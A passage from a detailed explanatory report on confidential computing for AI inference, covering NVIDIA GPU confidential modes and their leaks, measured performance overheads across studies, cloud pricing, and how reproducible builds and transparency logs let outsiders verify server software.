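None of these leaks revealed the contents of a prompt or a model's weights, but those travel by the CUDA path, which Gu and colleagues could not fully examine. For the other paths, they mainly recommend encrypting the headers, queues and signals as well as the contents. They disclosed the findings to NVIDIA's product security team before publication, and report neither a reply nor a fix. They tested driver versions 550 and 570, so later software may differ. At least one detail had already changed, as newer drivers use dedicated keys for wiping memory, while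 older ones reused a key from another task.

### From one GPU to eight

Many large models do not fit in one GPU's memory, so they have to be split across several. The test server's eight H100s were connected by NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs, but its confidential mode supported only one GPU per CVM at the time. Gu and colleagues therefore did not measure traffic between GPUs.

NVIDIA has since added a mode for Hopper called Protected PCIe, which it describes as protecting eight GPUs and four switches within one CVM. The mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and GPUs but leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed. Intermediate results, from which an attacker might reconstruct parts of a prompt, therefore pass through the switches unencrypted. Attestation in this mode covers the switches as well as the GPUs, so a customer can check the firmware and settings of both, but it does not protect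 against someone who taps the links.

Encrypting NVLink on this hardware would be cumbersome. Each of the 28 pairs of GPUs in an eight-GPU server would need its own keys. The sending GPU would have to encrypt the data and write it to a small unprotected part of its memory, and the receiving GPU would have to copy it from there and decrypt it. When a model is split across GPUs, they exchange data at nearly every step, so the extra work would add up quickly.

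Blackwell has encryption hardware in NVLink. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, this hardware runs at close to the link's full speed. Software support came later. NVIDIA first released confidential mode for the B200, a Blackwell GPU, with only one GPU per CVM and no way to replace the session keys at runtime. A forum user who assigned eight B200s to a CVM at that stage found that NVLink did not appear at all. A later post in the thread confirms that eight B200s work with encrypted NVLink under driver 590. In *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, NVIDIA lists support for up to eight GPUs on its B200 and B300 servers.

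It is well established that the feature exists and that large models run on it, but how well it protects the data is harder to judge. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* measures the speed of NVLink across eight B200s but assumes that the link is secure. The forum user looked for public documentation of the encryption and found none, and Nertney and Mandakolathur leave the choice of algorithms outside the scope of their white paper. To judge the protection, outsiders would need to know how the GPUs agree on keys and whether the headers are encrypted too, given what Gu and colleagues found about PCIe.

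Confidential mode also limits how customers can share a server. According to NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, confidential containers require every GPU on the host to be in confidential mode and assigned to the same virtual machine, so an operator can't rent out half of an eight-GPU server this way. It is also unclear whether several customers can share a single GPU. NVIDIA's first white paper showed this arrangement, but in *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, a user pointed out that the newer one omits it and was told only that the hardware might support it.

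### Direct access to the CVM's memory

The staging buffer is a compromise because software has to encrypt everything that crosses it. It also allows oversights like the one Gu and colleagues found, in which developers protect the contents of a message but leave its header unprotected. Newer CPUs and GPUs can avoid the buffer by using two standards. TDISP lets a CVM verify a device and then give it access to the CVM's private memory, and IDE encrypts the PCIe link in hardware. Intel's CPU support for this is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is called SEV-TIO. Any switch on the link must also support the encryption.

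This would remove a lot of complicated software from the path. It would also let the GPU read the CVM's memory directly, which would make the GPU part of what the CVM has to trust. Faulty GPU firmware could then expose data that the CVM had never sent to the GPU.

NVIDIA's white paper presents both direct access and the staging buffer as ways to bring Hopper and Blackwell GPUs into a TEE. When Gu and colleagues published, however, both generations still relied on staging buffers rather than direct access, according to the driver 590 release notes they cite. Linux 6.19 added the kernel's first support for the link encryption and device authentication in February 2026, and the developers planned to add the rest in later versions.

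### The rack-wide claim for Vera Rubin

NVIDIA says Vera Rubin NVL72 has a rack-scale TEE, a single security domain that includes the connections between the processors. VentureBeat likewise describes it as encrypting every bus in the rack. If it works as described, intermediate results from a model spread over the whole rack would never cross an unencrypted link. That would close the gap in Hopper's protection and extend Blackwell's protection from eight GPUs to 72.

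NVIDIA's Rubin racks were running at Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud by November 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). But a rack can run without its confidential mode, and the description of how that mode works comes from NVIDIA. Gu and colleagues examined the H100, which is two generations older, so their results neither support nor undermine NVIDIA's description.

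NVIDIA makes both the CPU and the GPUs in Vera Rubin, so the customer would presumably have to trust one company for both halves of the attestation evidence. This may make it simpler to attest the whole rack, but it removes the modest safeguard of having two manufacturers.

NVIDIA has also introduced Confidential Bare Metal, in which an AI company runs and verifies its own environment on a dedicated server and keeps the infrastructure provider outside the trusted boundary. This suits a model developer who wants to use somebody else's data centre. It changes little for the developer's users, who still have to trust the developer or attest its software.

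### Other accelerators

There is much less public evidence about other companies' chips. Google designs its own AI processors, called TPUs, and rents them to customers. But *Verifiable, private AI* (2026), Lugani and Narjala's overview of Google Cloud's new confidential computing products, describes confidential machines with NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs and lists none with TPUs. Even the Apple service that Google hosts combines Intel TDX with Blackwell GPUs, according to the overview. The overview describes no way for an outside customer to attest a TPU as they would an H100. It covers products for customers, so it does not show how Google protects TPUs in its own services.

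Google's confidential G4 machines pair a Blackwell GPU with AMD processors, which Lugani and Narjala say use AMD SEV. NVIDIA accepts SEV but recommends SEV-SNP for its protection against tampering, so customers should check which version they are getting.

AMD also sells AI accelerators, and its SEV-TIO specification covers the CPU's part in admitting a device to a CVM. The specification doesn't establish that a particular GPU can isolate its memory, encrypt its links or sign a report, so a customer would need evidence of all three before treating an AMD GPU as equivalent to an H100 in confidential mode.

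Researchers have also designed protections for IPUs, the AI processors made by Graphcore, and for NPUs, a broader class of chips built to run neural networks. Gu and colleagues observe that researchers can generally customise the hardware of such chips more freely than that of NVIDIA's GPUs.

### What closed firmware hides

NVIDIA has opened its kernel driver and some of its attestation tools, but the GPU firmware, the CUDA runtime and the part of the driver that handles user data remain closed. Gu and colleagues instrumented everything they could, but still had to infer which processor does what. They could not observe how the GSP starts SEC2, because that happens inside the chip. They also could not find out why SEC2 cannot encrypt.

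If attestation shows that a GPU's firmware matches NVIDIA's published values, the firmware has not been altered. But outsiders cannot tell whether the approved version contains a mistake or a hidden function, because they have no source code to compare with the hash. CENSUS met the same obstacle with Google's CVM firmware.

Researchers can study the closed software in the CVM by replacing the libraries it uses and watching the traffic it produces. With enough effort, they could probably determine whether the CUDA path leaks headers and queue positions as the other paths do. The 1,042 open registers and the firmware behind them are somewhat harder to study, and the quickest remedy would be for NVIDIA to publish specifications.

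## What the protection costs in speed

Confidential mode hardly slows a GPU's own arithmetic. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured 1,574 trillion operations a second on a B300, an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU, with the mode off and 1,570 with it on. The slowdown comes from the encrypted links around the GPU, so it depends on how often a workload uses them. Published overheads for serving language models range from about zero to around 60%, mostly because workloads and software differ.

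Studies report different slowdowns partly because they calculate them differently. If throughput falls from 100 tokens (words or parts of words) a second to 80, a study can report that the confidential server is 20% slower or that the unprotected one is 25% faster. The 20% figure is more useful for planning because it is the share of existing capacity that an operator gives up.

### A cost per command and a cost per byte

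*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid of Confidential.ai, is the most detailed comparison so far. They ran each workload twice on a server with eight B200 GPUs, once with protection and once without, using the same GPUs and disks. They switched on TDX and the GPU's confidential mode together, so their results show the total slowdown but not how much of it came from the CPU and how much from the GPU. They rebooted between runs because leftovers from an earlier test had once made a 2% loss look like 16%.

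Asad and Grunseid trace the slowdown to two sources. One is a fixed delay each time the CPU sends the GPU a command to run a kernel, a small program that might do a single matrix multiplication. Sending this command is called a submission. Confidential mode encrypts the channel that carries these commands, and a submission took 15.7 microseconds (µs) in that mode, compared with 3.45 µs ordinarily. The added delay of about 12 µs is the same however much work the command starts.

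The other slowdown occurs only when a model runs on several GPUs. Blackwell encrypts the NVLink traffic between them, which lowered the link's bandwidth by 11–18% in direct transfers. The slowdown grows with the number of bytes the GPUs exchange.

Twelve microseconds matter because a language model writes its answer one token at a time. Each new token requires a pass through all the model's layers, called a step, and the server usually does this for a batch of requests at once. For a single GPU, Asad and Grunseid's formula is

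added time per step = submissions per step × about 12 µs

They checked it on one B200 with Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, and vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models. The server handled eight requests at a time, so each step produced eight tokens. Without protection it generated 1,772 tokens a second, so a step took 8 ÷ 1,772 seconds, or 4.51 milliseconds (ms). With protection it generated 1,179 tokens a second, a third fewer, and a step took 6.79 ms. The 2.28 ms difference is about what 185 submissions would add at 12 µs each.

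Larger batches reduce the added time as a share of each step, because the steps get longer while the number of submissions stays the same. Asad and Grunseid expect that share to fall from half of an ordinary step to about 15% at the batch sizes of a busy service.

The formula is better for rough estimates than for exact predictions. Asad and Grunseid work backwards from the 2.28 ms to get 185. They say this equals the number of pieces into which vLLM divides a step, but they don't report a separate count. The delay per submission also varies. It rose to about 31 µs when all eight GPUs belonged to the same confidential machine, and it works out to 20.5 µs in another of their single-GPU tests. They advise treating 12 µs as a minimum.

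### How CUDA graphs remove most submissions

A CUDA graph is a recording of a series of GPU tasks. *PyGraph* (2025), a paper on compiler support for CUDA graphs, explains that a program normally launches each task separately from the CPU, which leaves the GPU idle between tasks. With a graph, the program records the series once and then starts all of it with a single command, so the GPU can move between tasks without the CPU's help. Serving software already used graphs on ordinary GPUs, but they save more time in confidential mode because each submission they avoid would have taken longer.

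Asad and Grunseid measured the effect with a synthetic program that imitates one step of a model and makes about 181 submissions. When they made the submissions one by one, the step took 2,644 µs without protection and 6,358 µs with it, about 2.4 times as long. When they captured the whole step in one graph, it took 2,500 µs without protection and 2,589 µs with it, a difference of 4%.

Real servers rarely achieve this. vLLM used graphs in the test with Qwen3.5-9B, but it splits the graph at every attention layer (the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones), which leaves many submissions. With graphs switched off, the same server fell from 246 to 127 tokens a second, a 48% loss.

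### The GPU waits for its own results

After each step, the server copies the new tokens from the GPU to the CPU. Serving software normally starts the next step during the copy, so the GPU doesn't have to wait. In confidential mode, the copy goes through the encrypted staging buffer, and the program that requested the copy has to wait for it to finish, which leaves the GPU idle between steps.

This explains some of the worst figures on a single GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured a throughput loss of 34–39% when running Qwen3-8B on an unmodified version of SGLang, another open-source serving program. With 64 requests at once, GPU utilisation fell from 74% to 57%. The loss was only 1.7–2.8% for a model whose design rules out overlapping steps in either mode, because the protection had no overlap to remove.

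A patch fixes this by moving the copy to a separate thread, so the rest of the server can keep running. With this and related patches, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of under 1% across a range of loads. Among ten other combinations of prompt and answer length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%. But they ran the patched test on Qwen2.5-72B, a model nine times larger than the one in the unpatched test. A larger model takes longer over each step, so a fixed delay would have slowed it by a smaller percentage even without the patch. Stronger evidence for the patch is that it cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 ms, matching the unprotected speed, although the paper does not name the model.

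Yin and Wang, who work at the confidential computing company Phala, found a similar loss on a B300 but attribute it to a different cause. When they served Qwen3.6-27B with vLLM, 128 requests at a time, confidential mode reduced speed by 26% and added 8.7 ms to each token. They traced nearly all of the delay to six small copies per step from the CPU to the GPU, each of which took about 1.4 ms in confidential mode and 0.03 ms without it. Extra submissions at 12 µs each would explain the delay only if there were more than 700 per step.

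Their explanation has a gap too. They tried combining some of the copies, and they tried reusing the same memory for them, and neither change made much difference to the time per token. What helped was to stop overlapping the steps, which in vLLM takes one setting:

| Qwen3.6-27B on one B300, tokens per second | Unprotected | Confidential |
|---|---|---|
| With overlap (vLLM's default) | 4,522 | 3,550 |
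| Without overlap | 4,153 | 4,104 |

Without overlap, the two modes differ in speed by about 1%. The setting recovers 57% of the original gap, and the rest is the normal slowdown from running without overlap. A worker-thread patch like the one for SGLang did better at heavier loads. With 512 simultaneous requests, it raised confidential throughput from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens a second, compared with 6,020 unprotected. Yin and Wang's summary describes this as recovering up to 92% of the gap, but by these figures throughput reached 92% of the unprotected level, which closes about half of the gap.

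Operators can apply the remedies without knowing which explanation is right. Knowing this matters more for predicting the slowdown with a new model or a faster GPU, since neither 12 µs per submission nor 1.4 ms per copy seems to hold everywhere. Both explanations imply a larger relative loss on faster GPUs, because the same delay is added to work that takes less time. Yin and Wang saw this in one workload, which lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the much faster B300, though the two machines needed different versions of vLLM.

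### Splitting a model across GPUs

How much encrypting NVLink traffic slows a model depends on how engineers divide the model across GPUs. In tensor parallelism, every GPU holds a slice of every layer and computes a partial result. The GPUs must then add these results together, an operation called an all-reduce, before any of them can continue. This happens in every layer of every step, so a slower link delays the whole model.

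Data parallelism gives different requests to different GPUs, so the GPUs exchange little data. Expert parallelism suits mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. Each GPU holds some of the experts, and a token's data travel only to the GPUs that hold the experts used for that token. Both methods avoid the constant all-reduce, but encryption still slows expert parallelism, which sends many small messages. Encryption raised the delay for a small write between GPUs from 3.7 to 14.5 µs.

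Asad and Grunseid ran most of their tests on several GPUs with MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion parameters, on the patched version of SGLang. With prompts of 1,024 tokens, answers of 2,048 tokens and 32 requests at once, the protection reduced speed by about 3% with tensor parallelism across eight GPUs and by 1.5% across four. They ran this case five times in each mode, which was necessary because single runs varied by about two percentage points.

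The four-GPU version also produced 94% as many tokens as the eight-GPU version, so an operator with eight GPUs would probably do better running two four-GPU copies than one eight-GPU copy. Going by the measured speeds, two confidential copies with 32 requests each would generate about 4,840 tokens a second, compared with 3,943 for one eight-GPU copy with 64 requests.

The eight-GPU loss rose to 14% when the answers were only 256 tokens long. The model reads all of a prompt's tokens together, so the GPUs exchange a lot of data at that stage and far less for each token of the answer. A long answer spreads the initial slowdown over more tokens. This explanation is plausible but does not fit every result. In a single run with prompts of 32,768 tokens and answers of 2,048, there was no measurable loss, even though this workload has four times as much prompt for each token of answer.

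The advice to prefer data and expert parallelism also has limited direct support. For MiniMax-M2.7 with some tensor parallelism, the loss grew from 9% to 14.5% as prompts lengthened from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. For Qwen3.5-397B without tensor parallelism in its attention layers, it shrank from 11% to 2%. The two tests used different models, and one ran on four GPUs and the other on eight, though Asad and Grunseid present the method of splitting as the only difference. The reasoning about traffic is sound, but the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the splitting.

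Training requires GPUs to exchange data constantly, and Asad and Grunseid report that the protection slows training on eight GPUs by 10–13%. Each training step took 13% longer for a model with 41 billion parameters and 11% longer for a mixture-of-experts model. The range excludes their test of the 41-billion-parameter model with numbers in the more compact FP8 format. Those steps took 24% longer, because FP8 speeds up the arithmetic but doesn't reduce the traffic between GPUs.

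| Workload on B200 GPUs | Overhead | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU, unpatched server | 34–39% | Qwen3-8B, 16 to 64 requests at once |
| One GPU, model that cannot overlap steps | 1.7–2.8% | Nemotron-3-Super-120B, 16 to 64 requests |
| One GPU, patched server | Under 1% | Qwen2.5-72B, up to 32 requests; up to 6.5% for some lengths |
| Four GPUs | 1.5% | MiniMax-M2.7, 2,048-token answers |
| Eight GPUs | About 3% | The same |
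| Eight GPUs, short answers | 14% | MiniMax-M2.7, 256-token answers |
| Eight GPUs, training | 10–13% | 24% with FP8 |

Two sets of figures in Asad and Grunseid's paper are inconsistent. They list a 10% loss for both kinds of collective operation they tested with NCCL, NVIDIA's library for exchanging data between GPUs. But the bandwidths beside those percentages fall from 185 to 156 GB a second and from 149 to 130, which are losses of 16% and 13%. They also give the speed of encrypted transfers from CPU to GPU as about 10 GB a second in one place and 3.5 in another, without explaining the difference. Yin and Wang measured 11.3 GB a second on a B300, which supports the higher figure. Neither inconsistency affects the serving results, which Asad and Grunseid measured directly.

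### Why other studies report other numbers

The first large study of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), found that the overhead depends on the model and was close to zero for Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model tested. The results of later studies differ more than one would expect from their hardware.

In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and colleagues at ETH Zurich served Llama2 7B with vLLM on H100 machines rented from Azure. Protection reduced speed by 4.4–7.5%, with the smallest losses for large batches and long prompts. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open design for a confidential AI service, includes tests of Llama-3 8B on an H100 with TDX. Compared with the same service running unprotected, the median loss of speed was 3.8% while writing the answer, and the first token arrived 6.7% later. For a single request with a 32-token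 prompt, the first token arrived 29% later because the GPU had so little work to do.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, used the same kind of GPU on Google's cloud and found much larger losses. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% for Mistral-7B and 21.1% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, calculated as a percentage of confidential throughput. As a percentage of unprotected throughput, the losses are 15.0% and 17.5%.

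Wang and colleagues also report that the first token took 22–28% longer to arrive with protection, but this range is probably a poor guide to the delay an ordinary user would notice. They sent Mistral-7B ten requests a second, although in a separate test the unprotected machine could complete only about 1.5 a second. The average wait for a first token was 280 seconds without protection and 341 with it, so the requests must have spent most of that time in a queue. When they instead kept a fixed number of requests in progress, protection increased the wait under heavy load by at most 6% for Mistral-7B and about 10% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

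Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B-A3B stopped gaining throughput at 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and at about 40 without it. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds without it. An operator who measures the overhead on a lightly loaded server could therefore run out of capacity sooner than expected. Wang and colleagues did not profile the server, so it is unclear why their throughput losses were roughly four to five times the median in *OpenPcc*.

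Some of the largest figures come from *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), which tested Llama 3.1 8B on an H200 with prompts and answers of only 128 tokens. It reports a throughput overhead of 63% for single requests and 35% for batches of 64. A small model in FP8 finishes each step very quickly, so any fixed delay takes up a large share of the time. The real losses may be smaller than these percentages suggest. A 63% loss of throughput would make each token take 2.7 times as long, but the time between tokens rose by at most 74%. If Schambach and colleagues divided the difference in throughput by the confidential figure, as Wang and colleagues did, the real losses were about 26–39%. Yin and Wang report a worse case on a B300, where GLM-4.7-Flash ran 1.3 to 2.4 times as fast without protection, depending on the number of requests. That is a loss of 23–59%, with the largest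 loss when serving one request at a time.

NVIDIA's own tests are among the more favourable. The company served Qwen3.5-397B on B300 GPUs with patched versions of SGLang and of FlashInfer, a library of GPU kernels, and lost 1.0–7.5% of normal performance. The larger losses came with prompts of 1,024 tokens, while losses with prompts of 8,192 tokens never exceeded 3.6%. In its summary, NVIDIA reports "up to 98%" of normal performance, which is close to its best result; its worst is 92.5%. It lists time to first token among its measurements but leaves it out of the published table.

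| Study | Hardware | Throughput lost | Authors' position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4.4–7.5% | University; Intel provided hardware for the project |
| *OpenPcc* | H100 | 3.8% (median) | Designed the system they tested |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 15.0% and 17.5% | Anonym, part of Mozilla |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | Probably 26–39% | Some work for Scontain, which makes the enclave software they used, and the cloud company STACKIT |
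| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Under 1% to 48% | Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | 1% to about 59% | Phala, a confidential computing company |
| NVIDIA | B300 | 1.0–7.5% | Sells the GPUs |

Companies that sell confidential computing have a reason to choose favourable workloads, and the low figures from NVIDIA and Confidential.ai depend on patches that a customer may not have. But both companies name the patches, and Asad and Grunseid publish their bad results alongside the good ones. The ETH Zurich researchers have nothing to sell, and their result falls within NVIDIA's range. A single-digit percentage overhead is therefore believable for a large model on a busy, well-configured server. For a small model on unmodified software, an overhead of a third is a safer assumption.

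### Loading a model

Protection slows serving only a little, partly because the weights stay in the GPU's memory. Loading them, however, requires sending all of them over the encrypted link. GPT-OSS-120B, the model in Yin and Wang's loading tests, takes up 59 GiB, or about 63 GB. The transfer would take 1.1 seconds at the 55.5 GB a second they measured on an unprotected B300, and 5.6 seconds at the confidential rate of 11.3 GB a second.

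Loading took 287 seconds with vLLM's standard loader. Encryption can't account for that, since the link could have carried the data about fifty times faster. The loader handled the files one after another and sent everything through a single CUDA context, which is a program's session with the GPU. In confidential mode, transfers within one context have to queue. Yin and Wang spread the work over eight contexts, prepared them in advance and cut the time to 8.4 seconds. Opening the eight contexts takes 5.2 seconds and closing them takes 3.9, so they kept both out of the loading time.

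The 34-fold slowdown that Yin and Wang report is a difference between two loaders, both measured in confidential mode, so it shows how much a good loader matters. They give no time for the standard loader without protection, so the example doesn't show how much the protection itself slows loading.

Services that swap models in and out of one GPU have to load a model each time they swap. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested this on an H100 and found throughput 45–70% higher without confidential mode, which means that confidential mode reduced throughput by 31–41%.

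Long conversations can cause a similar problem. To save GPU memory, a server may move a conversation's KV cache to the CPU and fetch it back when the user returns. In one of Yin and Wang's tests, fetching it in confidential mode increased the time to first token from 405 to 935 ms. Switching off vLLM's overlap reduced it to 413 ms.

### Start-up, debugging and links between servers

Attestation takes a second or two. Schambach and colleagues measured 1.16 seconds for a CVM and GPU together, with the verifier on the same host. *OpenPcc* reports 2.0 seconds through Intel's online service, or 3.3 seconds for the first attempt. Its clients reuse the result for up to five minutes, so most requests avoid the wait. A service that requires fresh evidence for every connection could not reuse results this way. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much longer a CVM takes to start than an ordinary virtual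 machine.

Engineers also lose some of their tools. In confidential mode, NVIDIA disables detailed tracing of GPU programs and restricts precise GPU timers, because both could leak what the GPU is working on. Asad and Grunseid found that the usual timing function can return negative values in this mode. Serving software often times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest, so unreliable timers can make it keep a slow one. One of NVIDIA's patches switches to a different clock to avoid this.

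Connections between servers may be the most serious limit for very large models. Network cards can normally read and write GPU memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this, so data must pass through the CPU at both ends. Chrapek and colleagues cite an earlier measurement of 3 GB a second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 GB a second between ordinary ones. Many large services process prompts on one group of servers and generate answers on another, so they must send the KV cache between them. Asad and Grunseid expect this arrangement to be harder in confidential mode but did not test it.

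None of these studies measures a model running across several confidential servers or a Vera Rubin rack. Yin and Wang recorded 510 GB a second between two B300s in one CVM, but had no measurement without protection to compare it with. There is also little data on the slowest requests, which matter more to users than the median request does.

### Electricity and price

Confidential mode can increase the energy used per token, although Asad and Grunseid conclude that it does not affect energy use because a waiting GPU draws less power. Their conclusion holds for energy per hour. On the unpatched server with 64 requests, power fell from 687 to 543 watts while throughput fell from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens a second, so each token took about 29% more energy. In their test without overlap, the energy per token was practically the same in both modes.

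Cloud companies may charge extra for the protection. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM pricing* lists an on-demand surcharge of $0.98 an hour for each H100, plus small amounts for processors and memory. For a machine with one H100, this adds about $1.10 an hour, or roughly 10%, to an ordinary price of about $10.90, which is estimated from the discount shown in Holori's *GCP a3-highgpu-1g Price*. But customers may not be able to buy the confidential version on demand. Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU* lists it only for spot use, which Google can interrupt, and for flex-start, in which the customer waits for a machine to become free. The surcharge is about $0.44 an hour for spot use and $0.51 for flex-start.

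Azure seems to charge nothing extra for confidential computing on its H100 machines. CloudPrice's *Standard NCC40ads H100 v5* lists the confidential machine at $6.98 an hour in one US region, and VPSBenchmarks' *NC40ads H100 v5 GPU Plan by Microsoft Azure* lists the ordinary version at the same price, without naming a region. Chrapek and colleagues tested these two machine types and found the confidential one 4.4–7.5% slower, which at equal prices makes each token about 5–8% more expensive.

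For small workloads, confidential computing may be cheaper on a CPU than on a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues also ran Llama2 7B in TDX on Intel processors with no GPU. With small batches and short prompts, the confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as the processors. The processors' cost advantage disappeared at a batch size of 128, or at smaller batch sizes when prompts were longer.

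## How outsiders can check the software

A matching hash shows which program a server is running, but not whether that program keeps prompts private. To learn that, someone has to obtain and study its source code or binary. If they study the source, they also need a way to confirm that the server's binary was built from it. They need a public record of every release too, because the company could otherwise show them one program and run another for a few chosen users. Very few users will do any of this themselves. The doctor with the chat assistant depends on strangers with the time and skill to inspect the program, and on an app that refuses to connect to software missing from the public record.

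### Rebuilding a program from its source

People read source code, but a processor runs a binary compiled from it. A company could publish honest source code and still compile a slightly different version for its servers. A reproducible build rules this out because anyone can repeat it and get exactly the same binary. For the image a CVM starts from, the process goes roughly like this.

1. The company publishes the source code and identifies the exact version by a hash.
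2. It lists every other input, such as the compiler, the system libraries and the build scripts, with a hash for each. Engineers call this pinning.
3. A script fetches the inputs, checks their hashes and compiles the program in a clean environment.
4. The script packs the results into a disk image, with the files in a fixed order and with fixed dates.
5. A tool calculates the measurements that the hardware should record when a CVM starts from this image.
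6. An outsider repeats all of this on another computer and compares the results with the company's image and with the measurements in a live attestation report.

Even trivial differences break the match. Many tools write the current time into their output, so two builds a second apart have different hashes even though the programs behave identically. Others record the name of the folder they ran in, generate random identifiers, or list files in whatever order the disk returns them. A build that uses several processor cores may store its results in the order the cores finish. If a library is not pinned to a fixed version, it may change between builds. Engineers have to find and remove each of these differences, for example by setting every date to the date of the last source change. Gloria Z notes that full reproducibility is still unusual and expects it to be especially hard for inference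 software, which tends to be complex and closed.

Inference software also tends to compile some of its code while running, which is called just-in-time compilation. That code is not in the image, so a reviewer has to study the compiler that generates it. Trail of Bits' *PCC*, a commentary on Apple's cloud service for AI, describes the technique, which Apple's servers do not allow, as common in machine learning and a steady source of vulnerabilities.

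A successful rebuild shows only that the binary matches the source. The source may still contain malicious code, and if the pinned compiler has a back door, everyone who repeats the build will get the same compromised binary.

*OpenPcc* compares six designs for private AI services and concludes that an outsider cannot rebuild any of the commercial ones and get matching measurements. For reproducible builds, it gives Apple partial credit and Google and Anthropic none. It gives three academic prototypes full credit because their source code is open. That seems too generous, because building the same open code twice often produces different binaries.

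### Relying on a trusted builder

A company that cannot make its build reproducible can have an outside service compile the program and sign a statement called provenance. This statement links the hash of the binary to a version of the source and a set of build instructions. GitHub Actions, which can run builds on GitHub's own machines, is a common choice of service.

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a framework for grading this kind of evidence. Its first build level requires only that provenance exist. The second requires a hosted build service to generate and sign the provenance. The third also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the build's own scripts. None of the three levels requires that anyone else be able to repeat the build.

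Signed provenance is weaker evidence than a reproducible build because users have to trust the build service. An intruder who took over the service could make it sign a false statement, and outsiders could not expose this by rebuilding the program, since an honest build might not match either. The service will also sign provenance for a private repository, which links the hash to source code that outsiders cannot read. Still, signed provenance is better evidence than the AI company's word, because a dishonest engineer at the company would have to compromise a second organisation to falsify it.

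### A public record of every release

A transparency log is a public list of releases to which the company can add entries but from which it cannot quietly remove any. Most logs use a Merkle tree, in which each hash covers the two below it. Suppose a log contains four releases, A, B, C and D, and H is a hash function:

```
              root = H(ab || cd)
             /                  \
     ab = H(a || b)        cd = H(c || d)
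      /        \            /        \
  a = H(A)  b = H(B)    c = H(C)  d = H(D)
```

The log's operator signs the root and publishes it. When a phone connects to a server that runs release C, the phone can calculate c from the measurements in the attestation report. The server sends two more hashes, d and ab. The phone hashes c with d to get cd, hashes ab with cd, and compares the result with the signed root. If they match, C is in the log, because finding other values that lead to the same root would require breaking the hash function. The phone doesn't need A, B or D. For a log with a million entries, it would need only 20 hashes from the server.

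Suppose the operator replaces B with a harmless B′ to hide that B ever ran. This changes b, which changes ab, which changes the root. Anyone who saved the old root can see that it no longer matches.

The root also changes whenever the company adds a release, so auditors need to tell growth from tampering. If E and F join the log, the new root is

new root = H(old root || ef)

where ef = H(e || f). An auditor who saved the old root asks for ef, calculates one hash and compares it with the new root. If the operator had altered B, the saved root would not fit, and the operator could not find a value of ef to make it fit.

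A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show the second to a single victim. Each log would be internally consistent, so the victim would notice only by comparing roots with somebody else. Outside organisations can make this harder by recording and signing the roots they see. Cloudflare runs WhatsApp's log, which at least separates the log's operator from the company it is meant to constrain. Apple gives researchers a tool that checks the consistency of its own log, according to its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*.

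The log protects individual users only if their apps check it before sending data. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that a user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose measurements match a release in the public log. Without this rule, Apple could write a special version that copies one person's prompts, approve its hash and send that person's requests to it. Attestation would still succeed, and nobody else would see the hash. The rule means that Apple would first have to permanently add the special version to the public log.

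### Who reads the log

The company could instead hide the trap in the release that everyone uses and have it act on only one person's requests. Apple tries to prevent this by removing identifying details from the information that accompanies a request and by sending the request through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address. But the prompt itself may contain a name that a program could search for, and Trail of Bits points out that there is practically no way to filter out all such details.

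That release would appear in the log like any other, and someone would have to analyze the software to find what was hidden in it. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days of logging it, or when the relevant updates become available, whichever is sooner. Until then, outsiders may know that a release exists without being able to examine it.

AI makes regular inspection more realistic. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test with 21 old logic bugs from four open-source projects. Claude Mythos 5 rediscovered 11 of them from the source code alone, and the newer Mythos 5.2 found 15. The models may have memorised some of the bugs from their training data, but Mythos 5.2 also found five of the nine that no model recognised when asked. It still missed six accidental bugs, so it would presumably also miss some back doors,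 which are deliberately hidden. But it could read every release, which few human teams have the resources to do.

### Making the software small enough to review

Administrators of an ordinary server can log in remotely, watch programs as they run and install new ones during an outage. The tools that let them do this could expose prompts, so a reviewer would have to examine each one. Apple built its servers without debugging tools or remote shells, which let someone type commands on a distant machine. It also left out general logging, which normally lets a program write any text to a file. Only records with a predefined structure can leave the server, so a reviewer can check a fixed set of fields instead of searching for every line of code that might save a prompt.

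The image in *OpenPcc* likewise has no shell, privileged account or package manager, and it opens one network port, for inference and attestation. These restrictions make a service harder to run. Trail of Bits warns that Apple's engineers may collect too little information to notice when users' requests drift from the model's training data and the answers get worse.

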